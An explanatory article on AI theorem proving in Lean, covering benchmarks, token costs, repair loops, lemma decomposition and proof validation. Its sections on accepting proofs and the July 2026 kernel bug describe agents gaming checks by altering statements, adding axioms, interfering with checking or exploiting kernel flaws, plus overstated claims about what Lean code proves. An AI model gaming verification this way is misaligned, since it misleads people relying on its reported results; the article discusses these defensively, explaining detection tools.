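# Language models that prove theorems in Lean: success rates, cost per proof, and how far cheaper models can replace the strongest ones

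## What a Lean proof is and what a model has to produce

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. A proof in Lean is code that a computer can check. Leo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft. Other proof assistants include Isabelle and Rocq, but mathematicians favour Lean, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Writing formal proofs by hand is slow. Hales gives the example of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres, whose formal proof took about 20 work-years.

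Language models now do much of this writing. Frontier models, the strongest general models available at a given time, are expensive to run for hours on a single theorem, so it matters which parts of the job a cheaper model can do.

### A theorem and its proof

Problem B1 of the 1988 Putnam competition, an annual contest for North American undergraduates, makes a compact example. Take two integers a and b, each at least 2. The claim is that some positive integers x, y and z satisfy xy + yz + zx + 1 = ab. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, print a Lean version with a proof that OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote. Here is the same argument, set out a little differently:

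```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 = a * b := by
  refine ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, ?_, ?_, ?_, ?_⟩
  · linarith
  · linarith
  · norm_num
  · ring
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement (ℤ means the integers, ∃ "there exist", ∧ "and"). Its first line introduces a and b and names the two assumptions about them, `ha` and `hb`. Everything after `by` is the proof. Each line of it is a tactic, an instruction that changes what remains to prove. Lean keeps track of what remains in a goal state, which lists the current assumptions and then, after the sign ⊢, the claim still open. Before the first tactic runs, the goal state is:

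```
a b : ℤ
ha : 2 ≤ a
hb : 2 ≤ b
⊢ ∃ x y z, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 = a * b
```

The first tactic, `refine`, supplies the three numbers and leaves a goal for each `?_`. These goals are to show that each number is positive and that the equation holds. `linarith` proves the goals that need only linear arithmetic (a − 1 is positive because a is at least 2), `norm_num` proves that 1 is positive, and `ring` proves the algebraic identity at the end. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

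Tactics are programs, some of them intricate, but Lean does not rely on their being correct. They build a proof term, a fully explicit derivation in Lean's underlying logic, and a small part of Lean called the kernel checks every step of it. According to the Lean language reference, the worst a faulty tactic can do is produce a confusing error message. The same protection covers proofs from a language model, since the kernel checks the finished term regardless of its source. However, *Type Checking in Lean 4* notes that anyone who does not export the proof and check it separately is also trusting other parts of Lean, such as the parser.

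A failed step produces a compiler error. If a program passes the text "two" to a function that expects a natural number, the error message shows the argument, its type and the expected type. Errors in proofs can point less directly to the mistake. If the `refine` line in the example above had supplied a, b and 1 instead, the proofs of the three positivity goals would still work. The error would appear on the last line, four lines after the mistake, where `ring` would fail to prove ab + a + b + 1 = ab.

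Most proofs use Mathlib, Lean's main library of definitions and proved theorems, which Hales puts at nearly 300,000 theorems and 2.5 million lines of code. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality can cite it from Mathlib, but the model has to know the theorem's exact name and the form in which Mathlib states it. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) found that the largest sources of error in their agent's proofs were picking the wrong Mathlib theorems and tactics or misusing them.

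### The same theorem as a skeleton

A person who knows how the proof should go can write its outline first and leave the details for later. Lean has a placeholder for this, `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof:

```lean
theorem composite_form (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧
      x * y + y * z + z * x + 1 = a * b := by
  have h1 : 0 < a - 1 := by sorry
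  have h2 : 0 < b - 1 := by sorry
  have h3 : (a - 1) * (b - 1) + (b - 1) * 1
      + 1 * (a - 1) + 1 = a * b := by sorry
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, h1, h2, by norm_num, h3⟩
```

Each `have` line states a small lemma, and the last line derives the theorem from them. The file compiles, with a warning that it uses `sorry`, but the theorem is not yet proved.

Planning this proof means choosing a − 1, b − 1 and 1, stating `h1`, `h2` and `h3`, and seeing that they suffice. Splitting a theorem into lemmas like this is called decomposition, and the model that does it is the planner. Sorry-filling is the remaining work of putting `linarith` in the first two gaps and `ring` in the third. A model that fills such gaps, one stated lemma at a time, is a lemma prover. Different models can do the two jobs. To make training data for their prover, Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, had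 a large general model write the skeletons and a 7-billion-parameter model fill the gaps, which saved computation.

Nearly all the difficulty in this example is in the plan. UT Austin's *PutnamBench* site notes that the proof "crucially requires" the choice of the three numbers. Automated tactics do the rest. In harder theorems, filling the gaps in the plan is also hard.

The compiler also helps much less with planning than with filling in the proofs. Lean checks that the lemmas imply the theorem, but not that the lemmas are true, because `sorry` closes any goal. In an example from the official Lean textbook, `sorry` closes 2 + x = 5 for an arbitrary number x. If the planner had picked a, b and 1 in the skeleton above and changed the lemmas to match, the file would still have compiled, but the lemma prover would have been left with a false equation, which it could not prove.

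### What the benchmarks contain

Researchers often test models on two collections of problems, miniF2F and PutnamBench. miniF2F has 488 school-level competition and exercise problems, including a test set of 244 used for scoring. PutnamBench now has 672 Lean problems from the Putnam competition, which draw on undergraduate analysis and algebra. Tsoukalas and colleagues started it with 640 problems, and Ren and colleagues scored their model on 658, so percentages from different years have slightly different denominators.

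In both collections, people wrote the Lean statements in advance, and the model only has to supply proofs. A statement can still be wrong. *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor) stresses that a Lean check shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author intended. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh, 2025) found discrepancies between the Lean and English statements for more than half of miniF2F's problems and released a corrected version. On the original set, a model can earn credit for proving something easier than the competition problem.

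Roughly 60% of Putnam problems ask for an answer as well as a proof. For example, a 2008 problem asks for all continuously differentiable functions that map each rational number to a rational with the same denominator. The answer is x + n and −x + n for integers n, and finding it may take most of the effort. PutnamBench stores these answers separately from the theorem statement, so a tester can either supply the answer or make the model find it. miniF2F includes the answer in the statement.

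### Tokens, prices and attempts

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that may be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Providers charge by the token, usually with separate rates for new input, output and cached input, which is input the provider has recently processed and stored. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* page lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash at $0.22 per million tokens of new input, $0.66 for output and $0.007 for cached input outside peak hours. Peak rates are double. At the expensive end of the market, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million tokens of input, $40 for output and $0.20 for cached input.

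The cached rate matters a lot for agents, which reread their own history at every step. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls, each of which rereads 40,000 tokens of history, takes in 500 new tokens of compiler output and writes 1,000. At Fable's prices, the run costs about $5 with caching and about $36 without it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash would do the same run with caching for about 10 cents. This comparison assumes both models need the same number of calls, which is often false.

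Papers report success rates for a given budget, usually as pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of k independent attempts solves. An "attempt" can mean different things. For *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), a specialist model trained to write Lean, pass@32 means 32 proofs, each written in one go. The same label also covers a mode in which the model revises a proof after reading the compiler's errors.

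The amount of work in one attempt varies even more when the prover is an agent. Requena and colleagues count a whole run of their agent as one attempt, however many drafts it goes through. *daVinci-Prover* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 30 interactions per attempt and compares its pass@8 results with other models' pass@32. Its eight attempts can include up to 240 rounds with the model, while 32 attempts by a prover that writes each proof in a single call take only 32 calls. An attempt by Aleph, a commercial prover, can be longer still. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* page reports an average of about six hours and 18 lemmas per proof.

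A pass@k figure reveals little about a prover's efficiency unless it is reported with a token budget or a cost. The clearest example is in Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) announcement. Leanstral 1.5, an open model specialized for Lean, solves 44 PutnamBench problems at pass@8 when each attempt is limited to 50,000 tokens, and 587 when the limit is 4 million.

### Three meanings of "small model"

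Much of the evidence on cheaper provers concerns "small" models, and the word covers three properties that often come apart.

One is the model's total number of parameters, or numerical weights, which determines how much memory it needs and so whether a university group can run it on its own machines. Goedel-Prover-V2, with 8 or 32 billion parameters, is small in this sense.

Another is the number of active parameters, the weights that the model uses for each token, which largely determines the cost of running it. Many recent models consist of separate blocks, or experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Leanstral 1.5 has 128 experts and uses four for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B* model card, so about 6 billion of its 119 billion parameters are active. DeepSeek-V4-Flash activates 13 billion of its 284 billion parameters.

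The seller sets the price per token and can change it. DeepSeek earlier advertised V4-Flash at $0.28 per million output tokens. It now charges more than double that, even off-peak, for a model of the same size.

| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 8 or 32 billion | all | open weights, no list price |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 119 billion | about 6 billion | free at launch |
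| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | $0.66–1.32 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | $1.98–3.96 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | not published | not published | $40 |

Models rank differently by parameters used per token, total parameters and price. The larger Goedel-Prover-V2 uses more than twice as many parameters per token as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but has about a ninth as many in total. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4*, thought DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the largest open-weight model when it came out in April, yet its output costs a tenth to a twentieth as much as Fable's.

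So a result showing that V4-Flash can fill gaps in a proof is useful to someone who wants to spend less, but not very useful to someone limited to a single graphics card. For comparisons with the best models of the day, "sub-frontier" is the safer term. It means weaker than the frontier models of the same date and usually much cheaper, whatever the parameter count.

### From whole proofs to agents

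Early neural provers mostly searched line by line. The model proposed a tactic, the proof assistant ran it, and the search continued from the new goal state. *MiniF2F* (2021) reported results for one such prover, GPT-f. Other researchers had models write the whole proof before compiling it, which is simpler but gives the model no chance to correct errors. General models were poor at this in 2024. GPT-4, given ten tries at each of PutnamBench's 640 Lean problems, proved only the 1988 problem above. Specialists such as DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and Goedel-Prover-V2 did better in 2025, and Goedel-Prover-V2 could also repair a proof using the compiler's messages. By January 2026, general models had improved enough for *Numina-Lean-Agent* (2026) to equip Claude Code, an ordinary coding agent, with tools for inspecting goals, searching for theorems and consulting other models. Larger systems now coordinate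 several such provers, with separate stages for planning and proving. Taylor (2026) recalls in *Lean for the working mathematician* that in February getting a model to formalize a research paper was far from trivial and the code was very poor, but that by November both had improved dramatically, at least for people with access to a frontier model.

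## Drafting, compiling and repairing a proof

Most of the leading provers of 2026 use some version of the same loop. A language model writes a whole proof, Lean compiles it, and the model uses any errors to try again. Requena and colleagues built a simple version, AxProverBase, adding its parts one at a time to measure what each contributes. It uses general-purpose models with no extra training in Lean.

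### One round of the loop

A round of AxProverBase goes as follows:

1. The model receives the Lean file with the theorem in it, its own previous attempt, the feedback on that attempt and a short set of notes from earlier rounds.
2. It can make one batch of searches, in Mathlib or on the web.
3. It writes out its reasoning and a new version of the proof, and lists any extra library files the proof has to import.
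4. Lean compiles the result. If there are errors, they go back to the model.
5. If the file compiles but still contains `sorry`, the model gets the goal state at each gap.
6. If no gaps remain, a separate model call reviews the proof for signs of cheating. An objection counts as a failure.
7. After a failure, the model updates its notes and the next round begins. The main experiments allow 50 rounds.

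Step 5 lets the model leave a gap on purpose to see exactly what remains to be proved there. The prompt illustrates this with a toy theorem, n + 0 = n. The model first tries `simp`, a general simplification tactic, which leaves a goal unproved. It then splits the claim by induction into two cases, zero and the step from n to n + 1, and puts a `sorry` in each.

Lean reports the two open goals, 0 + 0 = 0 and n + 1 + 0 = n + 1. The third attempt fills both gaps but uses a lemma name that Lean does not recognise. The fourth drops the induction and finishes the proof with `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. The example is contrived, since `rfl` alone proves n + 0 = n, but proofs of harder theorems develop in much the same way over more rounds.

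There is no separate planner here. The same model chooses the approach, writes the skeleton and fills the gaps, all in one file.

### Why more attempts stop helping

The obvious alternative to repair is to ask for many independent proofs and keep any that compiles. Suppose a model proves a given theorem with probability p in one attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is:

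1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a probability p = 0.05 of success, at least one of twenty attempts succeeds 64% of the time. If p is 0.0001, that falls to 0.2%, and it takes about 6,900 attempts to reach an even chance. When kp is small, the chance of success in k attempts is approximately kp, so doubling the number of attempts roughly doubles the chance but still leaves it small.

A benchmark score is an average over problems with very different values of p, the probability that a single attempt succeeds. In an invented benchmark of 100 problems, suppose p is 0.3 for five problems and 0.0001 for the other 95. The expected number solved is 1.5 after one attempt per problem, 5.2 after twenty and 5.5 after fifty. Twenty attempts are almost always enough to solve all five easy problems, so the next thirty add only about 0.3 to the expected total.

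Real models behaved much like this when Requena and colleagues drew 50 independent proof attempts from each model on each of 100 randomly chosen PutnamBench problems. With 20 attempts at each problem, the models solved only around 5% of them, and they hardly ever proved the most difficult ones this way.

Repair escapes the formula because its attempts are not independent. Here is a simple model of the difference. A proof has 20 steps, and the language model gets each one right with probability 0.7. The chance of a fully correct proof in one go is 0.7^20, or about 0.0008, and fifty independent attempts raise it only to about 4%. Now suppose that Lean identifies the wrong steps and the model rewrites only those, with the same 0.7 chance each time. After t drafts, each step is right with probability 1 − 0.3^t, and the whole proof is right with probability:

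(1 − 0.3^t)^20

That comes to 58% after three drafts and 95% after five. The model does better because it keeps the steps it got right, although it is no better at any single step than before.

In actual proofs, repair can stall. An error message can point to the wrong place, as in the Putnam example earlier. If the plan itself is wrong, some step has no proof, and rewriting won't produce one. Requena and colleagues saw diminishing returns over successive rounds, partly because an agent that sees only its latest attempt tends to repeat older mistakes.

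Even so, this basic form of repair gave the largest gain of any component tested. The agent in that experiment ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and received only its last attempt and the resulting errors. Repair also beat sampling on SorryDB, a benchmark of unfinished proofs from real Lean projects.

### Keeping notes and searching the library

To avoid repeating mistakes, an agent needs a record of them. The full transcript works poorly because it gets longer every round. As it grows, it makes each call slower and more expensive, degrades the model's output and eventually exceeds the model's context window. Requena and colleagues tried two shorter kinds of record.

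One version showed the model the full reasoning, code and feedback from its last five attempts. In the other, the model wrote its own notes. After each failed round, it reviewed its latest attempt, added any new technical insight to the notes and kept the lessons that still seemed useful. A lesson from round 3 could therefore still be in the notes at round 40, whereas the five-attempt history would have dropped it by round 9.

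The agent did clearly better with either the history or the notes than when it saw only its last attempt, and memory gave the second-largest gain, after feedback. With the notes, it proved about 7% more theorems than with the history, at a 20% lower total cost, and its results varied half as much between runs. For the same number of rounds the saving was 10%, so the rest presumably came from finishing proofs sooner.

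The evidence that memory helps is stronger than the evidence that one memory scheme is better than the other. One scheme proved 7% more theorems, but that is at most seven problems on a 100-problem set, and each configuration had only two runs. The error counts also support the benefit of memory. With memory and search, errors involving wrong names fell by 53% and syntax errors by 26%, which left more rounds for working on the open goals.

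The researchers added search last. The agent could query Mathlib with LeanSearch, which finds theorems by meaning, so the model does not need to know a theorem's name in advance. Search helped the least of the additions, which is a little surprising given how many of the agent's errors involved Mathlib. One likely reason is that the agent already had feedback and notes, and feedback immediately exposes a wrong theorem name. Search might have shown a larger benefit if the researchers had added it first.

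The agent could also search the web, where solutions to old Putnam problems are easy to find. Requena and colleagues allowed this because they cared more about whether the agent could write Lean that compiles, which they consider the main bottleneck, than whether it could find the argument unaided. The small gain from search suggests that looking up solutions did not inflate the scores much. Still, AxProverBase's results are better evidence about formalizing proofs than about discovering them.

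### Which models benefit

The same experiments compared Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro, all from late 2025. When the models wrote proofs in one go, each proved around 5% of the theorems with twenty attempts. All four improved a great deal inside the loop, but the Claude models proved about three times as many theorems as the Gemini models. Within each family, the more capable model gained more.

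A model that scores 5% on 100 problems has solved only five, probably the easiest, so the single-shot test could barely distinguish the models. A cheap model that matches an expensive one at writing proofs in a single attempt may therefore still fall well behind as an agent. Requena and colleagues conclude that the loop amplifies differences between models.

Part of the gap between Claude and Gemini came from bad imports, which have little to do with mathematics. Lean and Mathlib change constantly, and the Gemini models kept importing files from older versions or files that did not exist, even though the prompt gave the correct versions and the models had search tools to check them. Bad imports made up 56% of Gemini 3 Flash's errors and 33% of Gemini 3 Pro's, against 1.1% for Sonnet and 0.4% for Opus, and each one wasted a round.

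Better software around the model could probably reduce this weakness. A file that imports all of Mathlib seldom needs other imports, so the harness could discard the model's extra ones before compiling. These figures count errors rather than failed theorems, so they don't show how much that would have narrowed the gap. But they are a reason not to read the threefold difference as a difference in reasoning ability.

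The researchers also varied the thinking budget, the number of tokens a model can use for reasoning before it answers. Raising it from 10,000 to 32,000 tokens helped Opus as much as doubling the number of rounds, and cost much less. Sonnet, the cheaper Claude model, stopped improving at around 10,000. Gemini 3 Pro did about equally well on its low and high settings.

With Opus, the larger budget and 50 rounds, AxProverBase proved 54.7% of PutnamBench in a single run per problem. The specialist Goedel-Prover-V2 proved 13% with 184 attempts. AxProverBase had a newer and much larger model as well as a loop with memory and search, so the ablations better show how much the loop itself contributed.

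### When a finished proof counts

A loop like this accepts any file that passes its checks, and an agent with 50 tries at a hard theorem sometimes produces a file that compiles without proving the theorem. The agent may have altered the statement, assumed the hard part as a new axiom, or included code that interferes with the checking. AxProverBase's prompt may encourage this, because it includes an instruction never to give up and the line "You can prove everything that will be given to you." But the Lean statement of a badly translated benchmark problem can be false, and then it has no valid proof.

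*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to mislead. It classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious because of the risk, without implying that most of them are bad. A successful compile is therefore not enough to trust such a proof.

**No `sorry`, and only the standard axioms.** A file can look complete while relying on an unfinished lemma somewhere else. Lean's `#print axioms` command deals with this by listing every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Three are standard and harmless:

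- `propext`: two propositions that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: elements that a relation identifies become equal in the quotient.
- `Classical.choice`: Lean's version of the axiom of choice.

If a proof is unfinished, the command lists a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, as it would for the Putnam skeleton shown earlier. It also lists any axiom the model added to make the proof easier.

Lean's kernel checks every proof it receives, but a Lean file can contain programs that run during compilation, and these can add a theorem without sending it to the kernel. The tool lean4checker guards against this by reading the compiled file and passing its contents through the kernel again.

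A proof check should confirm that the original theorem statement and all the definitions it depends on are unchanged. Comparing only the theorem's text is not enough, because the definition of a term in it can change while the wording stays the same.

Two tools combine these checks. SafeVerify takes two compiled files, a target that contains the statement with a `sorry` and a submission that should fill it. According to the *SafeVerify* page on Reservoir, Lean's package registry, it replays both files in the kernel, confirms that every theorem and definition in the target reappears unchanged in the submission, and rejects any axiom beyond the standard three. It does not protect the computer from code that runs while the submission compiles, so users should compile submissions in an isolated environment (a sandbox). By default, it also does not replay the libraries that the submission imports.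 PutnamBench's maintainers have used SafeVerify on some of the submissions to their leaderboard, but the others may have had a lighter check.

Comparator, which the Lean developers built with feedback from the organisers of the AIMO competitions for AI mathematics, handles the sandboxing itself. Reservoir's *Comparator* page gives the procedure:

1. A person or a trusted program writes a challenge file that contains the statement.
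2. Comparator compiles the challenge and the proposed solution in a sandbox and exports both in a plain format.
3. It checks that the statement, and everything the statement refers to, is identical in the two exports.
4. It checks the axioms.
5. It replays the solution in Lean's kernel and, as an option, in nanoda, a separate kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in the programming language Rust.

The official guide calls Comparator the gold standard and suggests keeping it for high-stakes cases such as prize competitions. That advice is hard to reconcile with the guide's own view of AI-generated proofs. Lean's developers have since gone further by applying both Comparator and nanoda to submissions to their own benchmark, which is described on Reservoir's *lean eval* page.

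Comparator cannot fully check one kind of problem, in which the model must supply an answer as well as a proof. The challenge can leave a definition blank for the model to fill in. A model can fill the blank by restating the question as the answer, then correctly prove that the two agree, and the solution will pass every formal check. Comparator's documentation therefore requires an additional verifier, possibly a person, for every solution of this type.

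AxProverBase's acceptance step is lighter than either tool. It compiles the file, scans for placeholders, extra axioms and leftover suggestion tactics, and relies on the model reviewer to catch the rest. The reviewer can catch tricks that no rule covers, but it can also miss some. Requena and colleagues list SafeVerify and lean4checker among possible improvements.

These checks are the same for every model, so a proof from a cheap model that passes them is worth as much as one from an expensive model. Apart from any model reviewer, the checks use computing time but no tokens.

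### The kernel bug of July 2026

All of this rests on the kernel being correct. In July 2026 it was not.

A kernel is unsound if it can be made to accept a proof of `False`, the proposition with no proof. Every statement follows from `False`, so an unsound kernel can be made to accept a proof of anything. On July 25 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, made with AI assistance, that appeared to disprove the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers. The file contained no `sorry` and exploited a missing check in the kernel.

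On the forum Tildes, skybrian posted long extracts from Leo de Moura's account of the bug, under the title *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The fault was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types, which are data types whose definitions refer to themselves inside another type. The kernel dropped some parameters during an internal translation and so did not type-check them. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The developers had a fix ready an hour later. De Moura describes the problem as an implementation bug, not a flaw in Lean's underlying theory.

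That distinction matters because a flaw in the theory would affect every kernel that implements it. A 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner, cited by Hales, offers independent reassurance about the theory by showing that a logic of the same family can be translated into ordinary set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2 (2026-07-28)* (2026) acknowledges that the bug also got past Comparator, since Comparator replays proofs in the same kernel. Nanoda, a second kernel, did not have this bug and should have caught it, but a week-old version had a different bug, and Kumar's file exploited both. Lean's kernel failed to inspect part of the proof, and that part was written so that the week-old version of nanoda would accept it.

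Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and its fix came out a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the Lean fix, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find bugs like these.

Some evidence supports Breitner's view. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another soundness bug in the kernel with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1 (2026-07-22)* (2026), this bug did not affect Comparator, because it required hostile code to run in the same process as the kernel. The developers then searched for more bugs. The August release fixed several more problems, and The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0 (2026-08-10)* (2026) lists two soundness bugs that affected Comparator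 users, the Collatz bug and one other.

This probably casts very little doubt on published success rates. An agent could not have hit the Collatz bug by accident while writing ordinary tactics, because Lean's normal front end catches the faulty term. Reaching the bug took a program that passed a definition directly to the kernel. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, anyone who reviewed the resulting "proof", Claude included, could also see that it was cheating. The same post records a bet on whether an incorrect Lean proof will survive both AI and human scrutiny within a year.

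It is safer to check proofs with more than one kernel and to keep them all up to date. A second kernel can catch a bad proof only if it lacks the bug that let the proof through the first. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, shared the Collatz bug because its code for these types was ported from the original kernel. Slides that Lean (2026) published in June already listed four kernels and a public site where anyone can submit another and look for disagreements.

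Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, has since tried to make such checks routine. It planned a single command, `lake check`, to export and recheck a project, and Lean 4.36.0 now includes it. In its strictest mode, the command runs the official kernel and four independently written kernels, one of which has a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a proof of `False`.

### Four questions for AI-written Lean code

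In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has long promoted Lean, responded the next month with Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). It sets out four questions to ask about any Lean code when someone says a theorem is correct because "the proof is checked in Lean".

A Lean statement can compile without matching the informal theorem it is meant to express. Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that compiles and looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A subtler problem is code that proves a true result narrower than the paper's main one. For about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main result. In one of these papers, OpenAI claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question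 in algebra open since 1960, but the Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily assume it did.

Compiling a very large proof can take more memory than an ordinary computer has. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own computer quickly ran out of memory. He declined to make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled on it.

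*Does the code prove the theorem as stated?* Here the axiom list, SafeVerify and Comparator do the work.

*Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?* Other kernels are the best available test.

When Buzzard wrote, nobody had yet answered all four questions for many of the OpenAI papers. He had no reason to believe that any of them would fail.

Artificial Wasteland, a small website that publishes AI-written Lean proofs, has since checked its own work, and *The Footprint Moved* reports a check of 26 files. Two of them no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in the others now depended on an additional standard axiom, though no one had edited the files. The site's maintainers repaired both problems without changing any theorem. Six kernel checks then accepted all 26 files. Thirteen statements on the site's pages overstated what the Lean files prove.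 This was the most common fault, and no kernel can detect it.

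## Splitting a theorem into lemmas

Suppose a proof needs 18 lemmas, the average for the commercial prover Aleph, and a model can prove each of them with probability 0.8. If the model writes everything in one pass, it has to get all 18 right at the same time:

0.8^18 ≈ 0.02

Now give it four tries at each lemma. It fails all four with probability 0.2^4, or 0.0016, so the chance of a complete proof is:

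(1 − 0.2^4)^18 ≈ 0.97

Splitting also saves a lot of work. A model that writes whole proofs until one succeeds needs about 56 drafts on average, or roughly 1,000 lemma proofs, while retrying each lemma separately takes 22 or 23.

The formula has the same form as the earlier one for repair, but it fits separate lemmas better because Lean compiles each lemma by itself, so a mistake in one cannot cause an error in another.

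*Prover Agent* (Baba, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general version. If a theorem takes m steps and the model gets each right with probability p, the number of attempts at a direct proof grows like p^−m. If the theorem is split into lemmas of at most s steps each, the number grows roughly like p^−s. With 18 steps and p = 0.5, a direct proof takes about 260,000 attempts on average, while a lemma of six steps takes 64. The paper also shows that lemmas of roughly equal difficulty work best, and that splitting is guaranteed to reduce the number of attempts only when p is low enough, so an easy theorem may take fewer attempts to prove directly.

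### What the arithmetic assumes

The 97% figure assumes that the lemmas are true, that they imply the theorem and that attempts are independent.

Extra attempts to prove a false lemma are wasted, and Lean does not detect that a lemma is false while its proof is still `sorry`, as happened with the Putnam skeleton.

Lean checks that the lemmas, taken as assumptions, imply the theorem, and the system in *Turing Agent* (2026) accepts a split only after this check succeeds.

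The least realistic assumption is that tries are independent. A model that has failed at a lemma four times will probably fail a fifth time, because the failures are evidence that the lemma is hard for that model. One hard lemma can make a complete proof unlikely. If 17 of the lemmas have a 0.8 probability of success per try and the last has 0.05, four tries at each lemma give a complete proof only 18% of the time. More tries at all 18 would mostly be wasted, so it makes more sense to find the hard lemma and split it again.

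### Hilbert splits whatever fails

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, apply that idea recursively. Their system pairs a general model, which plans, with a specialist lemma prover. In the best version these are Gemini 2.5 Pro and the 32-billion-parameter Goedel-Prover-V2. Given a theorem, Hilbert proceeds as follows:

1. The lemma prover writes four proofs. If Lean accepts one, the job is finished.
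2. Otherwise, the general model searches Mathlib for useful theorems, writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean skeleton.
3. The general model restates each lemma as a separate theorem, including whatever assumptions it needs, and fills the skeleton's gaps by citing these theorems. Lean checks that the assembled file compiles.
4. The lemma prover makes four attempts at each lemma.
5. If they all fail, the general model judges whether the lemma is true and correctly stated. If not, it revises the skeleton.
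6. If the lemma seems sound, the general model tries to write a short proof itself, with Lean's errors as feedback. Hilbert abandons a failed proof that runs past 30 lines, since that length suggests the lemma needs splitting.
7. Any lemma that is still unproved goes back to step 2 as a theorem in its own right, down to a maximum of five levels.

The lemma prover runs before the truth check in step 5 because it is cheaper and because a valid proof already shows that the lemma is true.

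A problem from the 2002 AMC 12B, an American high-school competition, shows what one level of splitting can do. The theorem says that if 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/7 + 1/n is an integer for some positive integer n, then n = 42. The largest DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, failed to prove it in more than 8,000 attempts. Hilbert split it into these lemmas:

- The sum equals (41n + 42) / 42n.
- Therefore 42n divides 41n + 42.
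- If 41n + 42 = k × 42n for a natural number k, then k = 1.

With k = 1, the equation gives n = 42 immediately. Hilbert also stated a fourth lemma, which only applies the third to a particular k. The decomposition is a little clumsy, but Goedel-Prover-V2 could prove each piece.

On miniF2F, the lemma prover solved 75% of the problems when given four direct attempts at each. Hilbert solved 98.4% with two levels of splitting and 99.2% with five. Not all of that gain comes from splitting, because Hilbert also uses Gemini to write some of the lemma proofs, and the 75% baseline leaves Gemini out. There is better evidence that splitting helps from a test in which Varambally and colleagues stopped Gemini from writing lemma proofs. The success rate still rose with more levels of splitting, though Hilbert needed more of them to reach a similar score.

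On PutnamBench, which is harder, Hilbert solved 70% of the problems with many retries and 55.9% with one run per problem. In 45% of the failed single runs, the last step to fail was the proof of a lemma. The other 55% failed earlier, while Gemini was writing the skeleton or fitting the lemmas back into it, so planning was the more common point of failure even with a specialist model proving the lemmas.

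Recursion can also waste a lot of compute when the original plan is bad. Hilbert allows four skeletons for each theorem it splits, and each skeleton can contain another lemma that needs splitting. In the worst case, a single chain of such lemmas five levels deep could lead to more than a thousand skeletons.

### Goedel-Architect rewrites the whole plan

*Goedel-Architect* (Chung, Cai and colleagues, 2026) puts the plan for a proof in a single blueprint and revises it as a whole. The blueprint is a graph of the definitions and lemmas leading to the theorem, with the dependencies marked.

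Mathematicians already used blueprints to divide up large Lean projects, usually LaTeX documents that someone had to keep consistent with the code. Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026), in *LeanArchitect*, moved the blueprint information into the Lean file, where a program can read it. Goedel-Architect uses their tool.

It works in rounds:

1. **Write the blueprint.** From the formal theorem alone, the model writes a Lean file of definitions and lemmas, and lists for each lemma the earlier results that its proof may use. The prompt asks for lemmas that need at most one or two new ideas each. Lean checks the statements, and the software rejects circular dependencies and lemmas that don't contribute to the theorem.
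2. **Prove the lemmas.** Separate copies of the model work on all the lemmas at once. Each one sees its own lemma and the results that lemma may use, but not the rest of the graph. It can compile code and search Mathlib. It can also try to prove that the lemma is false.
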